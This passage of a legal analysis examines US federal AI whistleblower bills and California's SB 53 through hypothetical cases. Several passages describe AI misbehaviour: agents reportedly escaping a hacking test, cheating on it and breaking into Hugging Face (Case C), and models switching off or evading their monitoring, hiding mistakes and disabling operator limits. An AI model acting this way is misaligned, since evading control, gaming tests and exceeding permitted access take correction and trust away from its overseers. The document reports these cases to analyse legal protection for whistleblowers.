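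By day 3 the manager has known for two days, and the system has given wrong recommendations for about 400 more patients. Whether two days of inaction is a failure depends on the danger. It would not be one if the product were due for release next year. Here the company could have called the hospitals within hours, so it has very probably failed to respond appropriately.

But the dismissal is unlawful only if it was for a protected act, and her only act was the report on day 1. The company would argue that this report could not have been about a failure that began afterward. Under *Sylvester*, a report can be protected before a violation happens if the worker has factual grounds to think one is likely. That would help her if the manager had ignored her last two warnings, but not if she had no reason to expect him to ignore this one.

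The word "regarding" gives her a better argument. Information about the dosing error is also information regarding the company's failure to deal with that error, and the bill does not require the failure to come before the report. LawAI, a legal think tank, also paraphrases the danger branch broadly, as protecting disclosures "related to" a company's failure to respond.

The company's reading would also produce a strange result. An employer that fired the engineer as soon as she reported a danger would escape liability, while one that ignored the danger for a month and then fired her for a second complaint might not. The bill expressly protects reports to supervisors, and such a report will often be the first they hear of a danger. A judge would probably try to avoid the company's reading for these reasons, but the engineer could not be sure of that when she decided whether to speak.

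If she wrote to a member of Congress on day 4, the letter would qualify, because by then she could reasonably believe that the company had failed to respond appropriately, and the bill covers former employees. The bill would then protect her if the company tried to blacklist her in the industry because of the letter. The letter would not make her dismissal unlawful, because the company dismissed her before she wrote it.

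The review on day 10 comes after nine days and about 1,800 patients. It does not undo the company's inaction over that time or change what she reasonably believed on day 1. It may help her, since it suggests that the company took the danger seriously. A review would not be an adequate response by itself if the hospitals were still using the system without a warning.

| Day | Event | Had the company failed to respond? | Does the bill protect the day 1 report? |
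|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The engineer tells her manager | Probably not, unless it already knew | Not on a literal reading, unless it already knew or she had grounds to expect inaction |
| 3 | The company dismisses her | Very probably | Unsettled, because the failure came after the report |
| 10 | The company opens a review | Yes, and the review does not erase it | Unsettled, for the same reason |

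The company would be in a stronger position if it had opened the review on day 2, before dismissing her. It could then say it had responded within a day, even if the "review" was one email asking a colleague to have a look. Gitau and colleagues worry about this defense. The engineer would have to argue that the patients needed a warning rather than a review.

If Congress deleted the condition, the bill would protect her report on day 1, whatever the company did later. Under the current wording, she could improve her chances of protection by adding a sentence such as "This has affected patients for weeks, and nobody has warned the hospitals," because she would then be reporting a failure to respond as well as a danger. But few people who have just found a dosing error would think to phrase their warning that way.

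Congress could also keep the words and cover "a substantial and specific danger, or any failure to appropriately respond to one". This would protect first reports and make clear that a worker can also complain about how a company is handling a known danger.

### Senate Amendment 6115

Grassley submitted Senate Amendment 6115 to the annual defense bill on June 24, 2026, for himself and Coons. The Congressional Record (2026) lists it among 541 amendments from that day and notes that it was "ordered to lie on the table", which means a senator can call it up later, not that the Senate rejected it. It was still awaiting a vote on August 20, according to Sayidali and colleagues, and the Senate does not appear to have voted on it by early December.

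They say the amendment closely follows the bill, so it probably keeps the condition about the employer's response. If it does, the engineer in the example would face the same difficulty.

They also write that the defense version strengthens the approach by extending protection to contractors as well as employees. But Section 2(6) of the bill already covers current and former independent contractors, as Gitau and colleagues acknowledged a month earlier in an analysis with three of the same authors. The amendment would go further than the bill if it covered the staff of contracting companies, such as a researcher whose employer tests models for a developer, because the bill protects people only against someone who pays them for their work.

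### Section 113 of the Great American AI Act draft

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. Most of it covers subjects other than whistleblowing, including safety audits and the preemption of state laws on AI development. Section 113 copies much of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Obernolte sponsored in the House a year earlier, but its definition of what workers may report is very different.

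In section 113, "AI violation" means only a violation of federal law related to the development, deployment or operation of AI. The draft leaves out the danger branch of the definition and the category of AI security vulnerabilities. It also omits "committed during", which removes most of the argument that a wage violation at an AI company could count. It drops the exclusion for common commercial products, so a worker would not have to worry about whether AI inside a word processor qualifies.

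Losing the security category would matter most to an engineer who finds model weights on an open server. Other parts of the draft would require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, which include unauthorized access to weights. If a company hid a theft, an employee could report that it had violated this requirement. But leaving a server open would not necessarily break any federal law if nobody had yet exploited it.

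Bullock concludes that section 113 protects only people who report violations of federal law. He considers this a serious defect because state laws, including California's, already protect such reports. He adds that Trahan's office has signaled that it is willing to fix the defect.

His reading does not account for another phrase in section 113. Besides reports of AI violations, the section protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under paragraphs (8) and (9) of section 2302(b) of title 5, the main whistleblower provisions for federal employees. Paragraph (8) covers disclosures of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", regardless of how anyone responds to the danger. If this cross-reference is legally effective, section 113 would protect the dosing engineer's report on day 1.

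The broader reading seems better, though a worker would be taking a risk by relying on it. An employer would object that paragraph (8) concerns disclosures by federal employees and applicants for federal jobs, so a private worker cannot make one. But that argument would leave the reference protecting almost nobody, because the draft protects people only against an "employer", which must be a "person" engaged in commerce, and courts ordinarily read "person" as excluding the federal government.

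| Subject of the report | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Section 113 of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Violation of federal law connected with AI | Yes | Yes |
| Security lapse that exposes advanced AI | Yes | No separate category |
| Danger to public health or safety | Only with a failure to respond | Yes, if the reference to federal employee law works |
| Danger to national security alone | Only with a failure to respond | Not mentioned |
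| Refusing an order to break the law | Not mentioned | Yes, if the reference works |

Leaving out the words "national security" would exclude some reports that the bill covers. An analyst who found that an AI system had begun to miss missile launchers would again have to connect the errors to an injury to the public. But paragraph (9) protects employees who refuse an order that would require them to break the law, and those who help others exercise their rights to complain or appeal. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add similar protections to the bill.

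### Federal employees' rules in private companies

Paragraph (8) also covers gross mismanagement, gross waste of funds and abuse of authority. These terms make sense in a government agency, where officials spend public money and exercise public power, but they are much less clear at a private company. The Merit Systems Protection Board measures gross waste against the benefit the government could expect from the spending. If executives at an AI company spent $20 million on a party, the loss would fall on the shareholders, and Congress probably did not mean an AI law to protect an accountant who complained about it.

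Congress solved this problem when it extended similar protections to contractors' staff. The general contractor statute covers gross waste of "Federal" funds, and mismanagement or abuse of authority connected with a federal contract or grant. Section 113 has no such adjustments.

It also does not say that the other disclosures must concern AI. A literal reading would protect a baker who reported a dangerous gas oven, since nearly every business counts as an employer. A court would probably resist turning a section on AI whistleblowers into a general law for private employment, just as it would resist the widest reading of "committed during" in the bill. The court could require some connection with AI, but it would have to add that requirement itself.

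The secrecy rules would also fit private companies poorly. Paragraph (8) generally excludes disclosures that a law specifically prohibits, and it has special channels for classified information, including agencies' inspectors general, which private companies don't have. A company's lawyers might also argue that trade secret law specifically prohibits the disclosure, although section 113 separately lists regulators and Congress as proper recipients.

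The simplest fix would be to write the danger standard directly into the draft's definition of AI violation, including the words "national security" but omitting the condition about the employer's response. Workers could then find the rule without consulting a law written for civil servants. The FRONTIER Act keeps the core of the draft's oversight rules but has no whistleblower provision.

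## Do the definitions reach catastrophic risks that break no law?

A worker who warns of a lawful catastrophe, and has no security lapse to report, can rely only on the danger branch. The argument that it protects such a worker has five premises:

1. The danger branch does not require a breach of any law.
2. A catastrophic AI risk can be a substantial danger to public safety, public health or national security.
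3. It can also be specific.
4. Somebody failed to respond to it appropriately.
5. The worker reported it through a "lawful act" to a recipient on the bill's list.

If all five premises hold, an employer who fires the worker because of the report breaks the law. Premises 1 and 2 are secure, but premise 3 fails for many of the warnings AI researchers most want to give. Premises 4 and 5 depend on details that a worker can partly control.

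### Testing the premises

Premise 1 follows from the text, because the bill joins its two branches with "or", and the danger branch would add nothing if it covered only dangers that already broke federal law. An employer could argue that the label "AI violation" and the word "misconduct" in section 3 imply lawbreaking, but a company can behave badly without breaking a law. Bullock and Arnold note that railroad workers already have protection when they report "hazardous safety or security conditions". They also explain why, with new technology, it would be a mistake to wait until a danger is illegal. The file-sharing service Napster began in 1999, and the Supreme Court did not settle the legal position of its successors until 2005. AI companies replace their best models within months, so an engineer who waited for the courts would be reporting on a model that was no longer in use.

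Premise 2 is just as well supported. The Federal Circuit thought a rise in traffic accidents was serious enough, and the bill sets no upper limit on how grave a danger can be. Senator Coons's office quotes him describing the bill as a way of learning when AI "poses a substantial danger". A judge who finds a predicted catastrophe hard to believe is doubting its likelihood, which bears on premise 3.

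Under *Chambers*, whether a danger is "specific" depends mainly on how likely the harm is and how soon it may come. A report of a catastrophic risk can pass that test, as the Senate committee's example of the reactor engineer shows. It is much more likely to pass if it names a system, explains how the system could cause the harm and gives the system's release date. Bullock and Arnold expect the bill will probably not protect people who report "highly speculative future harms".

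Premise 4 requires only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate, but for catastrophic risks, nobody may know what an adequate response would be. If no known technique would make a system safe, the company could argue that it is doing all that anyone can. The worker could answer that the appropriate response is then to wait. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published in August 2026, OpenAI wrote that safeguards must stay ahead of risks, "including pacing capabilities when needed to meet that standard". An OpenAI employee could quote that sentence as the company's own standard for an appropriate response.

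For premise 5, supervisors, regulators and members of Congress are listed recipients, but a post on social media does not go to a listed recipient. It is harder to say whether a report to one of them is a "lawful act".

### Trade secrets and the "lawful act"

The evidence for a catastrophic risk is often something a company keeps secret, such as test results or training methods. A worker who gives it to an outsider without the company's consent may be liable under trade secret law, and the company could then argue that the report was not a lawful act.

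Since 2016, section 1833(b) of title 18 has given immunity from federal and state trade secret law to someone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". An engineer who discloses a trade secret to warn a senator about a danger that breaks no law does not meet that condition. The bill's term "AI violation" does not help, because the bill only forbids employers to punish people who report a failure to respond to a danger, and does not require anyone to respond.

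Still, a report without immunity is not automatically illegal. The federal crime of stealing trade secrets requires an intent to economically benefit someone other than the owner, and an engineer briefing a congressional committee has no such intent. A civil suit would be easier for the company, which would have to show that the engineer disclosed a secret without consent while under a duty to keep it.

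An employee's duty of secrecy usually comes at least partly from a contract, and under section 3(c) of the bill, no contract may waive or alter the rights the bill creates. A confidentiality agreement that made a report to Congress unlawful would alter the worker's right to make that report, so section 3(c) should defeat most claims for breach of contract. The company would answer that the bill protects only lawful acts, so if trade secret law already forbids the disclosure, the worker has no right under the bill that a contract could waive. It would also argue that employees owe some duty of secrecy even without a contract.

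The worker's argument seems stronger, because the bill protects only reports of specific dangers, and a worker can seldom show that a danger is specific without inside information. On the company's reading, workers would have to give details to qualify for protection but would lose it by giving them. Even so, Bullock and Arnold point out that the threat of a lawsuit can silence people who would win it.

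A worker can reduce the risk by reporting to a supervisor, which keeps the information inside the company, or by giving Congress a test result without the test method. Congress could remove most of the doubt by extending section 1833(b) to reports of a substantial and specific danger.

Section 3(c) does not help people who want to warn the public, because the bill creates no right to do that. Sayidali and colleagues recount that Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. The bill would have stopped OpenAI from using such an agreement to block a report to Congress, but it would not have freed him to speak to the public.

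### Disagreement with a lawful policy

The Whistleblower Protection Act has an exclusion for lawful policy decisions, in section 2302(a)(2)(D) of title 5. The AI bill has no such exclusion, but an employer could ask a court to read one into it by arguing that a company's management decides how fast to build AI.

Adding the exclusion would do little for the employer. It has an exception for dangers, so whether a report qualifies would depend on the danger standard with or without the exclusion. A court would also have little reason to add it, since the drafters copied the danger standard from the same law and left the exclusion out.

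A report that mixes a hazard with an opinion might be only partly protected. Suppose a researcher sends a senator a ten-paragraph letter. Nine paragraphs argue that the company should stop racing its competitors, and one describes a test in which a model switched off its own monitoring. A judge could consider each paragraph separately, as the merit board did with Teresa Chambers's statements, and protect only the one about the test. The company would say that it fired the researcher for the other nine. If the protected paragraph contributed to her dismissal, the company would have to prove that it would have dismissed her for the rest of the letter alone.

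### Five cases

The table gives a verdict on five cases. Each assumes that an employee reports the facts to a member of Congress and is fired for it.

| Case | Danger branch | Federal-law branch |
|---|---|---|
| A. A company releases a model although tests suggest it helps with biological weapons | Probably yes, if the safeguards are weak | Only if the company misled customers or investors |
| B. A company shortens safety testing and has found no hazard | Probably no | Only if the company claimed to have finished the tests |
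| C. A model gets out of its test environment and into another company's systems | Probably yes, once the company knew of the problem and carried on | Probably no crime, though an engineer might reasonably believe there was one |
| D. A researcher believes that building ever more capable AI risks human extinction | Probably no | No |
| E. Internal monitoring is weaker than the public account suggests | Only if the employee can identify a particular danger | Only if the public account was misleading |

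### Case A: a model that helps with biological weapons

Companies look for this ability with uplift trials, which compare how well people perform a task with and without a model's help. Suppose 12 of 40 untrained volunteers complete a set of planning tasks with the model, and 4 of another 40 do so using internet searches. The company plans to release the model next week behind a filter that its own testers can usually get past. An employee sends these facts to a member of Congress.

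The danger is substantial, and the weak filter is evidence of an inadequate response. The company would attack premise 3 by arguing that nobody would die unless an attacker appeared, obtained the materials and succeeded. It could compare the report to the losing warning about nuclear detection, which also depended on an event that might never happen.

The employee could reply that such attackers already exist. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and had blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. The employee also knows when the model will become available to such people. These facts do not prove that an attack would succeed, but with the trial results they give a judge something to assess, which a bare estimate of the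 odds of a pandemic would not. The employee would probably be protected, though a cautious judge could still call the harm too remote.

Amodei mentioned the trial results to explain why Anthropic has strong biological safeguards. If a company got the same results and added a filter that its testers could not defeat, it would be hard to say that the company had failed to respond. An employee who still thought the release unwise would probably lose a claim under the Act.

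Bullock and Arnold describe a similar case in which a safety evaluation shows that a new model can, with some manipulation, plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that employees consider easy to get around, and misrepresents the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold call it highly uncertain whether this conduct is illegal. The employee has a stronger claim under the danger branch than in the biological case, because a hacker needs no laboratory and fewer steps separate the release from the harm. The false public statements could also bring the report within the federal-law branch.

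### Case B: shortened testing with no hazard found

Cutting a test short can raise the risk of releasing a dangerous model even if nobody has found anything wrong. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. If six weeks of testing would find the ability 90% of the time, the chance of unknowingly releasing a dangerous model is 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%. If one week of testing would find it only half the time, the chance is 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%, five times as high.

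An employee who reported the cut would probably still lose, because they would not know whether the model was dangerous and so could not name a dangerous ability or explain how it would hurt anyone. The prison psychologist Richard Herman lost for a similar reason when he criticized a safeguard without identifying an inmate who needed it. Premise 4 also fails, because a company can hardly respond to a danger that nobody has found.

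This result gives companies an incentive to test less, because a company that tests less learns of fewer dangers and its employees have less to report. Luskin's proposal to cover failures to follow a company's own safety protocols would fix the problem wherever a protocol set the length of the tests.

The employee would have a much better case if a test had caught an earlier model giving dangerous advice and the company had skipped that test on a new, more capable model. The company would then have known of the danger, and its decision not to check for it would be the failure to respond.

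### Case C: a model that enters another company's systems

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were taking a test of their hacking abilities, which OpenAI ran with fewer safeguards than it applies to its public products. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, report that the models were trying to cheat on the test. What an employee could usefully have reported depends on the date:

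| Date (2026) | What happened, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed an agent using the internet when it should not have had access |
| July 5 | Security staff opened an incident after an outage, fixed some weaknesses and later let the tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents regained access to the internet |
| July 10 to 12 | Agents found and used a way into Hugging Face's systems |
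| July 19 | A security alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly disclosed its role |

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant the agents' earlier activity was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure.

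An employee who reported the problem in late May could have described a real event, but the company would have had little time to respond. The strongest report would have come on July 9, from someone who knew that the tests had resumed and that agents were online again. At that point the danger was present and the first repair had not worked. By September, OpenAI had quarantined the research model's weights, delayed some training and tightened its safeguards, so an employee would have had to explain why those steps were not enough.

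The July 9 report would probably qualify under the bill. The company could argue that a break-in at one technology firm does not endanger the public. The agents obtained only limited private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data. But OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. An engineer could reasonably believe that the next target might be a hospital or a power company. Sayidali and colleagues use the incident to show that it is doubtful current law would protect an employee who saw the risk beforehand.

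A federal crime is less likely. The main computer-crime statute, section 1030 of title 18, requires intentional access, and by OpenAI's account nobody told the models to enter Hugging Face's systems. Recklessly allowing the break-in fits the statute poorly, because even its reckless-damage offenses require intentional access. The answer would change if an employee had known the agents were inside Hugging Face and let them continue. OpenAI says it connected its agents to the break-in on July 20, the day before it disclosed its role.

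Merken and Scarcella describe a bill that would require AI developers to file a report when a model behaves dangerously, for instance by trying to get around human supervision. If Congress passed it, a company that hid such behavior would break federal law, and an employee could report the concealment without showing that the danger was substantial or specific.

### Case D: the belief that AI may cause extinction

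Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a public warning that both companies were "gambling with our lives". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure of competition, though not fake, and argued that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

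The bill would not have protected Coxon. He resigned, so nobody had punished him for a report, and he published his warning on X, which is not a listed recipient. He gave up equity that was due to vest two months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), but he lost it by resigning. It is harder to say whether the bill would protect a researcher who sent the same argument to a senator and was fired for it.

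The researcher's main problem is that Hubinger's figure, a 10% chance over ten years, is a personal estimate about systems that do not exist yet. The probability is less of a problem. Spread evenly, it is about 1% a year, and 10% of eight billion people is 800 million expected deaths. A judge would not call a bridge's collapse improbable if it had a 10% chance of happening within a decade, but an engineer could also show the judge the cracks. Hubinger regards the risk from current models as low and worries about AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human abilities, as City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* reports. Coxon does not see today's systems as an immediate threat either, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. The researcher's letter would therefore resemble Chambers's prediction that understaffing would "almost surely"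 cost a life, which the merit board found too speculative.

She would have some good arguments. The bill covers dangers from developing AI as well as from using it. If she worked at Anthropic, Hubinger's agreement would be strong evidence under *Sylvester* that someone with her training could hold the same belief. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", which supports premise 4. However, a reasonable person must be able to believe that the danger is specific as well as real, and many experts can share a fear without being able to say which system will cause the harm, or how. Her view that private companies should not make this decision is a policy opinion, however sensible.

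A report about a particular system would bring her much closer to protection. For example, she might know that the company plans to let a named model direct its successor's training in March, that the model hid mistakes from its monitors in tests, and that managers refused to delay. She could still mention extinction as the worst possible outcome, but her protection would not depend on persuading a judge that it was likely.

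### Case E: monitoring weaker than the public account

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers three kinds of catastrophic risk: AI that acts against its developers' intentions in high-stakes settings, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed the part about the first risk.

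Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tended to agree with Anthropic that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because the safeguards were strong. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but METR says that nothing was redacted and that it did not change its conclusions.

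Suppose an Anthropic employee who knew the withheld examples told Congress that the monitoring was weak. Under the danger branch, the company could point out that METR's reviewers also judged the risk to be low. Weak monitoring leads to harm only if a model also does something harmful. A general complaint about monitoring would therefore probably fail.

An employee's report about one gap could succeed. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists "An instance of unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources" in its contents. An employee who found such agents and saw managers leave them running could describe the system, what it could reach and the failure to respond. If the company had shut the agents down at once, the employee would have no such failure to report.

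METR's reasoning would also help an employee worried about the next model. If the risk is low mainly because current models are limited, it may not stay low when the company puts a much more capable model under the same monitoring. The words "may pose" cover a danger that depends on a planned deployment, so an employee with test results for the new model would not have to wait for its launch to report the danger.

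Under the federal-law branch, the employee would have to identify a claim about monitoring that was likely to mislead customers or investors about something important to them. Leaving examples out of a public report is not deceptive in itself, especially if the company discloses that it has withheld material. If the claim misled investors, Sarbanes-Oxley may also protect employees of publicly traded companies, as Bloomberg Government notes. Anthropic had filed to go public by late October 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

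### Are the definitions too vague for employers?

The law firm Fisher Phillips warns companies to expect complaints about "allegedly biased algorithms, safeguards deemed insufficient, or other subjective concerns". Much of the bill's language gives employers some reason to worry. The bill does not define "appropriately", "comparable" or "specific", and a restaurant chain that uses AI to schedule shifts has no safety team to tell it which complaints are serious. The firm suggests that industry groups may want to comment on the bill's scope if it could cover every employer that uses AI tools.

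The best reply to the objection that the definitions are vague is that an employer can obey the law without knowing exactly what they mean. Bullock and Arnold point out that the bill imposes no affirmative duties. It does not require a company to fix a danger, delay a product or answer a complaint. A manager who is unsure whether a complaint describes a substantial danger can comply by not punishing the person who made it. A vague safety standard would be a much heavier burden, because the company would have to guess how to build its product.

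Companies sometimes need to dismiss people who have also complained, and an unclear definition still makes it harder to predict whether a dismissal will lead to a trial. The requirement that a belief be objectively reasonable screens out some weak claims, but judges often leave that question for a hearing. Some of the complaints on the Fisher Phillips list are less subjective than the firm suggests. For example, software that screens job applicants may violate federal employment law if it discriminates by race, and a report about it would fall under the federal-law branch.

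Vague wording also hurts workers, who have to decide whether to speak before any court has interpreted the bill. An employer can wait a week on its lawyers' advice before dismissing someone, but an engineer who has just seen a dangerous test result may have to decide that afternoon whether to report it.

### Are the definitions too narrow for diffuse or long-term risks?

Some of the risks that worry AI researchers don't come from any single product. Many companies might each hand a few more decisions to AI until people could no longer take them back, or competition might push every developer to test a little less each year. An employee could see this happening without being able to name one dangerous system or one employer who had failed to respond. Case D shows the same difficulty with a risk that is extreme but distant.

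Congress could use a looser standard. In Bloomberg Tax, Poppy Alexander describes a failed 2025 Colorado bill that would have protected workers who raised reasonable public safety or security concerns with management or the government. Under that wording, the researcher in Case D would have had a strong claim, and the employee in Case B would have had a fair one.

One objection to broader protection is that it would make confidential information easier to misuse, and Bullock and Arnold defend the words "substantial and specific" partly for that reason. But this objection is weaker for reports to Congress than to the press, since members of Congress don't compete with AI companies. A looser standard that covered only reports to Congress and regulators would carry less risk than one that covered reports to anyone.

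Whistleblower laws are most useful for facts that only insiders know. The argument that superintelligence could cause extinction is public, so people outside the companies can make it without risking their jobs, and Congress did not need a protected disclosure to hear it. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the time Axios interviewed him. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk in the days that followed, helped by AI company chiefs who called for a slowdown.

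This reply is incomplete because long-term risks also depend on secret facts. An employee might know that AI now does most of a company's research, or that each new model is harder to monitor than the last. Neither fact is a specific danger, so the danger branch would probably not cover a report of either one alone. Yet Congress would need both facts to judge how close the risk in Case D was.

Loosening the word "specific" is one way to get such facts to Congress, but it would also protect many ordinary opinions. Requiring developers to report the facts would be more precise. If they had to tell a federal agency how much of their research is done by AI and how well their monitoring works, an employee who knew the figures were false could report a violation under the federal-law branch of the definition, no matter how distant the danger was.

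## California's SB 53: a higher threshold for danger and a second route

California already requires the largest AI developers to tell the state about some of their risks, and it protects employees who report that a developer has violated its duties. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places the developers' duties in the Business and Professions Code, starting at section 22757.10, and the whistleblower rules in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code.

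Section 1107.1 protects whistleblowers by two routes. An employee can report that a frontier developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. An employee can also report that the developer has violated SB 53, whether or not anyone is in danger. Either way, the employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" the claim, a standard close to the federal bill's reasonable-belief rule.

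### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Under section 1107, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's work with a foundation model will materially contribute to a very large harm. A foundation model is a general-purpose model, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

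- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that people could find in much the same form without a foundation model, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as a loss of property.

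The list of model behaviors may exclude more warnings than the casualty figure does. An AI agent that opens the wrong valve at a chemical plant could kill thousands of people, but that would be an accident, not murder, and the agent would not have evaded anyone's control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the list also omits cyberattacks, murders and thefts that a human directs the model to commit, whatever their scale. An employee who learned that criminals could use a model to shut down a power grid, and that the company had ignored the problem, would have a strong claim under the federal danger branch and a weak one under California's.

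The single-incident rule also excludes harms spread across separate incidents. LawAI gives the example of a model that threatens hundreds of deaths through separate channels and at different times. The rule could also exclude the AI system that recommended the wrong drug dose for 200 patients a day, because each overdose would probably be a separate incident.

The danger from a catastrophic risk must also be "specific and substantial". California reversed the word order of the federal phrase without obviously changing the meaning, so its judges could look to *Chambers* to decide what makes a danger specific. "Substantial" adds little, since any harm that passes the other tests is already enormous.

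### 40 deaths, 60 deaths and $1 billion

Suppose an AI agent that helps to run a hospital network has repeatedly switched off the limits its operators set. An employee of the developer estimates how many patients would die if it shut down the network's equipment. Under SB 53, the risk is catastrophic if the estimate is 60 deaths, but not if it is 40 and nobody else would be seriously hurt. The federal bill has no such cutoff, and Teresa Chambers did not need to show a danger of nearly 40 deaths when she warned about traffic accidents.

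California's threshold applies to the size of the possible harm, not to expected deaths:

| What the employee expects | Expected deaths | Above California's threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| One incident that will certainly kill 40 people | 40 | No |
| One incident that will certainly kill 60 people | 60 | Yes |
| A 10% chance of one incident that kills 400 people | 40 | Yes, if a 10% risk is "material" |
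| 30 separate incidents that will each kill two people | 60 | No |

Serious injuries count as well as deaths. If the shutdown would kill 40 patients and seriously injure another 15, the total of 55 would pass the threshold.

Few employees could estimate a death toll so exactly. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would cause. This overstates the burden, because SB 53 requires only reasonable cause to believe, not proof. If an employee's honest estimate ran from 30 to 90 deaths, she could reasonably believe that there was a material risk of more than 50. LawAI's milder objection, that a threshold this hard to calculate will discourage reporting, seems right, because an employee deciding whether to risk her job cannot know if a judge will accept her estimate.

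The property threshold works in the same way. Suppose an agent breaks into a power company's network without human oversight and could destroy a lot of equipment. Damage of $1.1 billion would pass the threshold. Damage of $900 million would not, so the risk would qualify only if the attack would also kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. A further $300 million fall in the value of the company's shares would not change this, because lost share value doesn't count as property damage.

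A warning about purely financial harm could go unprotected even if the loss exceeded $1 billion. An AI agent that stole $1.1 billion from bank accounts would meet the definition of catastrophic risk, but the whistleblower must also show a danger to public health or safety, and customers who lose their savings are not obviously in physical danger. The federal danger branch sets no dollar threshold, but it probably would not cover the theft either unless the loss were serious enough to threaten national security.

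### Who may report a danger

SB 53 protects reports of danger only from a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Labor Code recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone accesses, changes or takes a model's weights without permission, and this results in death, injury or property loss
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
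- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to produce that behavior

The Business and Professions Code, which determines what developers must report to the state, has a narrower version of the item on model weights and excludes thefts that cause only financial loss.

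The enacted text uses these incidents to determine which jobs make someone a covered employee. Those employees may report a danger that the developer's activities "pose", even if it lies entirely in the future. The Public Press instead treated the incidents as the list of problems that employees may report, and concluded that the law mostly protects warnings after someone has been hurt.

The definition of covered employee still seriously limits who is protected, though how much is unclear. LawAI explains that a broad reading could include everyone with any responsibility for information security, because stolen model weights could lead to a critical safety incident. A narrow reading could include only safety team members who work on catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks the wording probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but that a court may have to decide.

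People outside those jobs also see dangers. A salesperson might learn that a customer is close to getting a model's help with a nerve agent, or a data center technician might notice an AI agent running on machines that nobody assigned to it. If the company fired either of them for reporting the danger to the state attorney general, it could argue that managing risk was not part of their job. The federal bill would not allow that defense, because it covers employees and independent contractors whatever their duties.

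Reasonable cause would not help an employee who was mistaken about being covered, because the phrase applies only to the content of the report. The employer must also actually be a frontier developer, meaning it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies seldom publish how many operations they use. In January 2026, LawAI counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, although Anthropic had called itself a frontier AI developer in a letter supporting SB 53, reprinted in the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). An engineer at a smaller company might not know whether the law applied to her employer until after it had fired her.

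A covered employee can report only to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate, discover or correct the problem. A company lawyer might be neither the employee's superior nor a covered employee. Employees also can't report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, even though developers must send their own incident reports there.

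Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee may use it in good faith, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for her belief. LawAI notes that an employee could therefore use the channel properly and have no protection under section 1107.1 if the company identified her.

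### How the whistleblower section changed before it passed

California lawmakers added most of these limits late. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the version of July 8, 2025, which protected any employee of a large developer, as well as outside firms that helped a developer assess or manage catastrophic risk and those firms' staff. Under that version, a whistleblower had to show only a catastrophic risk, not also a specific and substantial danger.

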